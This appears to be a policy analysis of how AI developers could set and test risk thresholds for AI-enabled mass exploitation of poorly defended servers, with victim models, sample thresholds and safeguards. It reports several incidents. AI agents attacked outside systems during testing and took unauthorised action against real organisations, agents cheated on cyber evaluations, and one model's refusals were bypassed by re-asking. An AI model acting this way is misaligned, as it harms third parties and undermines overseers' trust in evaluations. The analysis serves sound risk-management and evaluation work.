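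### Three ways to treat soft targets

Developers could count only hardened targets, add soft targets as a second catastrophic anchor, or put soft targets in a lower tier with lighter safeguards. The table compares these choices.

| | Hardened targets only | Soft targets as a catastrophic anchor | Soft targets as a lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who comes closest? | Meta, for its two hacking thresholds | No developer explicitly, though Google DeepMind's wording allows it | OpenAI, with its High threshold |
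| What happens to the agent that can take over 20,000 servers? | It triggers no extra safeguards | It triggers the strictest safeguards | It triggers safeguards before release |
| What is the main advantage? | Fewer false alarms and less friction for defenders | Strong protection if small breaches can add up to a catastrophe | Protection against misuse without stopping development |
| What is the main danger? | Weaker models get no safeguards despite being useful to many attackers | The strictest measures apply to models that may cause only moderate harm | The developer may treat a very large attack as routine |

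Murphy and Stone provide much of the case for taking soft targets seriously, but they address their recommendations to vulnerable organisations and governments and do not propose a threshold for AI models. The Frontier Model Forum does not clearly support any of the three positions.

People who think catastrophic attacks on poorly defended systems should count could point to how OpenAI treats biology. A model can reach the Critical level there by completing the whole process of producing a "regulated or novel biological threat" without human help, so the threat can be one that is already known. Under the same rule for cybersecurity, an agent could be Critical if it carried out a whole campaign without human help, even with old exploits.

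A known pathogen could kill a vast number of people, whereas mass exploitation has so far caused much smaller losses, which weakens the comparison. Anyone who places old exploits in the top tier must show that AI could plausibly close that gap, perhaps by causing many hospitals to fail at once or more damage than repair firms could handle. Correlated losses make this possible, but nobody has good evidence of how likely it is.

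A lower tier requires showing only that a model could substantially increase existing harm, which is how OpenAI defines High. Its safeguards could also match the danger more closely. A hosted model helps criminals only if they can use it, so restrictions at release may prevent most misuse without stopping development. Those restrictions would not help if somebody stole the model or if it attacked outside systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

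The lower tier's usual lighter safeguards, such as account checks and monitoring, do not work for open-weight models once people run them on their own machines, and users can retrain these models to stop refusing requests. OpenAI says a decision to release weights can require a new assessment, and that its tests should take into account whether attackers could retrain the model. A company that put mass exploitation in a lower tier would still have to decide whether that tier allowed it to publish the weights.

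## How could a threshold for soft targets be written and tested?

A threshold for soft targets could be based on how many more neglected systems an attacker can take over with a model than with older tools, given the same fixed time and budget. A developer could test this on a representative sample of simulated machines. Existing evaluations cover parts of the task, mainly how many known flaws a model can exploit and how quickly, but no published evaluation seems to measure the cost or human work needed to compromise each victim.

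### Existing thresholds with soft targets or numbers

G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, already has a threshold that includes soft targets. It refers to automating powerful attacks "against unsecured or secured targets" in a way that could cause critical damage. A tester would still have to decide how much damage is critical. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compare G42's wording with that of other developers. They criticise many of the thresholds for concentrating on novel threats, which could lead developers to overlook how AI changes more common attacks.

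A few thresholds contain numbers. The threshold from Magic, which develops AI for programming, includes a tenfold cut in what an expert attacker pays to find zero-days or break critical infrastructure. A 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled people's productivity on key cyber tasks. OpenAI later removed that measure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

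A threshold for mass exploitation needs a minimum number of victims as well as a comparison with existing tools, because a ratio alone doesn't measure the scale of the harm. If a model raises the number of servers a novice can breach from two to 20, that is a tenfold increase but not much of a threat. If it raises a skilled crew's total from 15,000 to 20,000, the increase is only a third, but there are 5,000 more victims.

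Some developers have dropped cyber thresholds. Anthropic, for example, removed the cyber category from the policy it published in February 2026, although it still tests its models' hacking abilities, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026).

### What existing tests measure

| Quantity | Closest existing tests | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly disclosed flaws that a model can exploit | Xiao and colleagues' Firefox and Windows tests, OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws | How many real systems have each flaw |
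| Time from a fix to a working exploit | Xiao and colleagues' tests | Time to find and attack the targets |
| Cost per compromised system | None, though several tests record the cost of an exploit or a run | How far an attacker can reuse the same exploit |
| Success across varied machines | Guan and colleagues' worm experiment | Patched and irrelevant machines |
| Human labour per victim | None | Real cases give only rough estimates |

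The share of flaws a model exploits is the easiest quantity to measure, but small samples make it imprecise. Mythos Preview exploited eight of the 18 Firefox flaws (44%) and eight of the 21 Windows flaws (38%). If these were random samples, the 95% confidence intervals would run from 22% to 69% and from 18% to 62%. Both intervals include 40%, so if the threshold were set there, we couldn't tell whether the model was above or below it.

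The choice of flaws also matters. CVE-Bench is closer to mass exploitation than the browser tests because it covers web applications. *CyberEvolver* (2026) notes that CVE-Bench includes only flaws with a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. But a benchmark usually counts each flaw equally, however many servers have it. If nine flaws affect 1,000 servers each and a tenth affects 91,000, a model that exploits only the first nine scores 90% but can reach just 9% of the servers. Weighting each flaw by the number of exposed systems would fix this. The test should also include weak passwords and unsafe settings, or it would miss attacks like the FortiGate campaign.

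Time should be measured from when an attacker can first see the fix, which may be before users can install it. Comparing a model's speed with that of existing attackers is harder, because they are already fast. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that, among flaws that attackers exploited, the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026, mostly before AI agents could develop exploits. A faster model can hardly speed up attacks that already start on the first day, so it may matter more for flaws that nobody would otherwise have exploited.

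Benchmark designers sometimes avoid cost limits. Lee and Brumley limit agents on ExploitBench by the number of turns, because prices differ about tenfold between models and a cost limit would penalise the expensive ones. A turn limit is sensible for comparing skill, but an attacker has to pay those prices.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one long run against "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. At those prices, one run against each of 20,000 companies would cost $1.7 million, $920,000 or $23,800, respectively. However, none of these models completed the attack, and DeepSeek's got less far than the other two, so the prices don't show what a successful attack would cost.

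Guan and colleagues' network of 33 machines is the best existing test of variety. They plan to restrict access to the worm but release the test environment openly, so others could run different agents on the same machines.

Measuring human labour per victim needs a different kind of study. The Frontier Model Forum describes controlled trials in which one group uses a model and another uses existing tools, such as search engines. Researchers could give both groups the same set of neglected servers and record how many hours of work each break-in took.

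Two real cases suggest how large the numbers might be. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. If the criminal worked 160 hours, each victim took a little over nine hours. In the FortiGate campaign, one person working eight hours a day would have had about half an hour per firewall. These figures aren't directly comparable, because extorting an organisation takes much more than logging in to a firewall, so a threshold has to define what counts as a victim.

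### A simple model of the number of victims

The number of victims can be estimated as:

victims = exposed systems × share still unpatched × share the attacker reaches × success rate

Suppose 100,000 systems have a flaw when the fix comes out. The attacker reaches 40% of those still unpatched and succeeds against half of those reached. The table compares owners who patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days with owners who patch half every seven days.

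| | Half patched every 30 days | Half patched every 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched on day 1 | 97,700 | 90,600 |
| Unpatched on day 30 | 50,000 | 5,100 |
| Victims of an attack on day 1 | 19,500 | 18,100 |
| Victims of an attack on day 30 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Attacking on day 1 instead of day 30 roughly doubles the number of victims among slow patchers and multiplies the number among quick patchers by almost 18. Speed therefore matters most against owners who patch quickly. An attacker who waits until day 30 but reaches 80% of the unpatched systems has 20,000 victims among slow patchers and about 2,000 among quick ones. Against slow patchers, an attacker gains about as much from reaching twice as many systems as from attacking 29 days earlier.

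Speed matters even less against badly neglected systems. If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every 180 days, 89,100 are still vulnerable on day 30, compared with 99,600 on day 1. Many real groups of owners probably patch at a mixture of rates. If a fifth of the systems never get the fix and owners patch half of the rest every seven days, about 24,100 remain vulnerable on day 30. Attacking on day 1 then produces less than four times as many victims as attacking on day 30.

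Cost often determines how many systems an attacker can reach. Suppose an attacker has $12,000, spends $2,000 developing an exploit and pays $1 per attempt. The attacker can try 10,000 of the slow patchers' 50,000 unpatched systems on day 30. If half the attempts succeed, there are 5,000 victims at $2.40 each. If an attempt costs 20 cents, an attacker with the same budget and no more skill at writing exploits can try all 50,000 systems and reach five times as many victims, 25,000, at 48 cents each.

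The model simplifies patching. Owners may patch faster once they hear of attacks, and they may not patch at a steady rate. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart on day 11, according to Xiao and colleagues. Some systems that count as patched could also still be compromised. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not completely remove the flaw.

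### Three sample thresholds

The following sentences are illustrations. No developer has adopted them, and the numbers would need much more justification.

- Exploit share: "Within 24 hours of a fix's release, the model can write working exploits for at least 40% of serious flaws in internet-facing software."
- Server count: "In one week, with $10,000 of computing and eight hours of a novice's time, the model can take control of at least 5,000 of 100,000 neglected servers, and at least ten times as many as the novice could with the free tools of 2021."
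- Added harm: "Under its planned release conditions, the model is likely to add at least $1 billion a year to losses from attacks on soft targets."

The table applies them to the two invented agents from the beginning, one that took control of 20,000 small-business servers and one that breached a well-defended bank.

| | Agent that took over 20,000 servers | Agent that breached the bank |
|---|---|---|
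| Exploit share | Might not cross | Probably crosses |
| Server count | Crosses if the attack was cheap enough and free tools would have taken no more than 2,000 servers | Does not cross |
| Added harm | Depends on the victims' losses and the number of attackers | Does not cross on the bank attack alone |

The exploit-share wording could miss the agent it is meant to catch. That agent adapted a public exploit for a five-month-old flaw, so it may be unable to write one from a new fix. The bank agent probably can write one, but it needs $100,000 of computing per target, so flagging it would be a false alarm for mass exploitation. This wording would work better as an early warning than as the threshold.

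The server-count wording fits the two cases better. It excludes the bank agent, which is fine if a separate threshold covers hardened targets. It also excludes a model that adds little to a free scanner and a public exploit. But it would raise a false alarm if the 20,000 break-ins turned out to be harmless. It would also miss a model that helps each of 100 novices breach 1,000 servers, though together they could breach 100,000. A developer could lower the limit for models with many users, but this would cause more false alarms.

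The added-harm wording deals with both problems in principle, because it counts losses and includes every attacker. If each firm lost $50,000, the 20,000 break-ins would cross the threshold, but if each lost $500, crossing it would take 100 such campaigns a year.

Anterola and colleagues show how a developer might calculate added harm. They multiply the number of attack attempts by the success rate and the loss per success, then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. They adjust the result for how widely the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service has a factor of 1, restricted access has a lower factor, and releasing the model's weights openly can have a higher one.

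In an example from Anterola and colleagues, based on a model with Mythos Preview's abilities, access would have to fall to about 1.5% of the public level to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, which implies that full public access would add about $67 billion a year. But they chose many of the inputs themselves, and they start from an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cyber harm, when the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The method is better for choosing a sensible limit on the number of servers than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed it.

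### Making the test reliable

A developer could estimate how many of 100,000 servers an agent would take over by testing a sample. Suppose testers draw 200 configurations at random from a survey of real neglected servers, and the agent takes control of 60. The estimate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%, or 24,000 to 37,000 of the 100,000 servers. If the agent takes only ten, the interval runs from about 2% to 9%, which includes 5%, so testers would need a larger sample to apply a limit of 5,000 servers. Testers would also have to measure the resources used to prepare the attack separately from those used for each attempt, since only the second amount grows with the number of targets.

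Anterola and colleagues propose a simpler test, in which a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete all 32 steps of "The Last Ones". They fix the computing budget and the number of attempts in advance, which makes it harder for a company to stop testing when it likes the result. They also require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky run does not decide the outcome. But with the type of interval they use, a single success always puts the lower end above zero (about 0.25% for one success in ten attempts). A higher minimum, such as 5%, would solve this.

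The token limit and the model version can also change the result. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59% on this network when the token limit rose from 10 million to 100 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, up from three for an earlier version. A developer should therefore test the version it plans to release, with at least as much computing as an attacker could afford.

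Memorisation can inflate scores on old flaws, and Astra did far worse on recent V8 flaws than on older ones. A soft-target test needs both old and recent flaws, because attackers use old ones against neglected systems and recent ones against systems whose owners haven't yet patched them. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) explains that fresh tests take work to build because flaws in closed-source software are usually impossible to reproduce, and those in open-source software often have missing components or vague descriptions.

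Grading can also go wrong. *CyberEvolver* describes an early version of CVE-Bench that checked for one type of database attack by looking for a particular command in the logs, so a failed attempt could count as a success. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, according to its list of publications. Hiding a secret on each server and asking the agent to retrieve it would give better evidence of a break-in, provided the agent can't get the secret any other way.

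AISI's network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so it is a poor test for hardened targets but a more reasonable one for neglected servers. It still differs from mass exploitation because the agent starts with access to the network. A soft-target test should start the agent outside the network, mix vulnerable servers with patched and irrelevant ones, and include whatever protection neglected servers usually have, such as a hosting company's firewall. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* describes a benchmark that moves from single flaws to networks and finally to a real firewall, which would be a useful model.

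Testing against defenders could hide progress that matters for soft targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 100% success rate for Astra on a set of tasks about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models' success rates at avoiding detection were almost equal, at 52% and 51%. An attack on a monitored network might fail because it is detected, but an attack on a server that nobody watches mainly requires finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

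To measure marginal uplift, testers need a stronger baseline than the scanners in Fang and colleagues' study. One group could use a scanner, public exploits and a simple script, while the other uses the same tools plus the model. The baseline group's tools should stay the same from year to year.

Patch rates will also change. In the earlier example, an attack on day 30 has 10,000 victims if owners patch half of their systems every 30 days, but about 1,000 if they patch half every seven days. If a developer used current patch rates in the test, a model could drop below the threshold without becoming less capable. A clearer approach would keep the test network fixed for comparing models and use current patch rates only to estimate harm.

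Developers can't safely make the test fully realistic by giving agents open internet access. On 28 July 2026, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber evaluation with such access. AISI's *Incident Report* found that agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Simulated servers are less realistic, but attacks on them don't disrupt anyone's business.

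### Which safeguards would fit?

Detecting bulk misuse is particularly well suited to mass exploitation. A developer could limit how many outside systems an unverified account can attack or scan in a day. With a limit of 50, the agent that took over 20,000 servers in a week would have reached at most 350 from one account, and would have needed 58 accounts to match the original total. Criminals can open extra accounts, so the developer would also need to look for the same activity across accounts. The limit would not stop an attacker who already has an exploit that runs without the model.

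A hosting company that checks 50,000 customers' websites for an old flaw may look much like a criminal. Vetted access could help if the company proves who it is and which systems it may test. TechInformed reports that OpenAI plans to require identity checks and legal commitments from trusted users, and to respond to abuse by reducing their quotas, making them log in again, or lowering or removing their access. These graduated responses suit a soft-target threshold because a false alarm need not cut off a legitimate user. The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organisations may be unable to meet strict vetting requirements.

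Early access for defenders helps only if it leads to patched systems. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, part of its Daybreak initiative, helps open-source projects fix flaws, and more than 30 projects have committed to take part. That should reduce the supply of new flaws, but it does not install existing fixes on, for example, a dentist's server. Another Daybreak programme puts OpenAI's models into security companies' products, which may reach more owners of such systems.

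In the victim model, a head start could help owners who patch quickly much more than those who patch slowly. If defenders get seven days before attackers can use a flaw, owners who patch half of their systems every seven days reduce the number of vulnerable systems from 100,000 to 50,000. Owners who patch half every 30 days reduce it only to about 85,100. A developer would help slow patchers more by helping to automate patch installation than by giving them a few days' warning.

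None of these safeguards applies to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, because the developer no longer controls access to it. The model's refusals may also offer little protection. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a cyber task, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. A soft-target threshold for open-weight models therefore has to apply before the developer publishes the weights.

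A developer could delay publishing a model to give owners time to patch. If owners patch half of the remaining systems every 30 days, a two-week delay would reduce the number vulnerable to an existing flaw from 100,000 to about 72,400. The delay would not protect against flaws disclosed after publication, because attackers who kept a copy of the model could use it to exploit those flaws.
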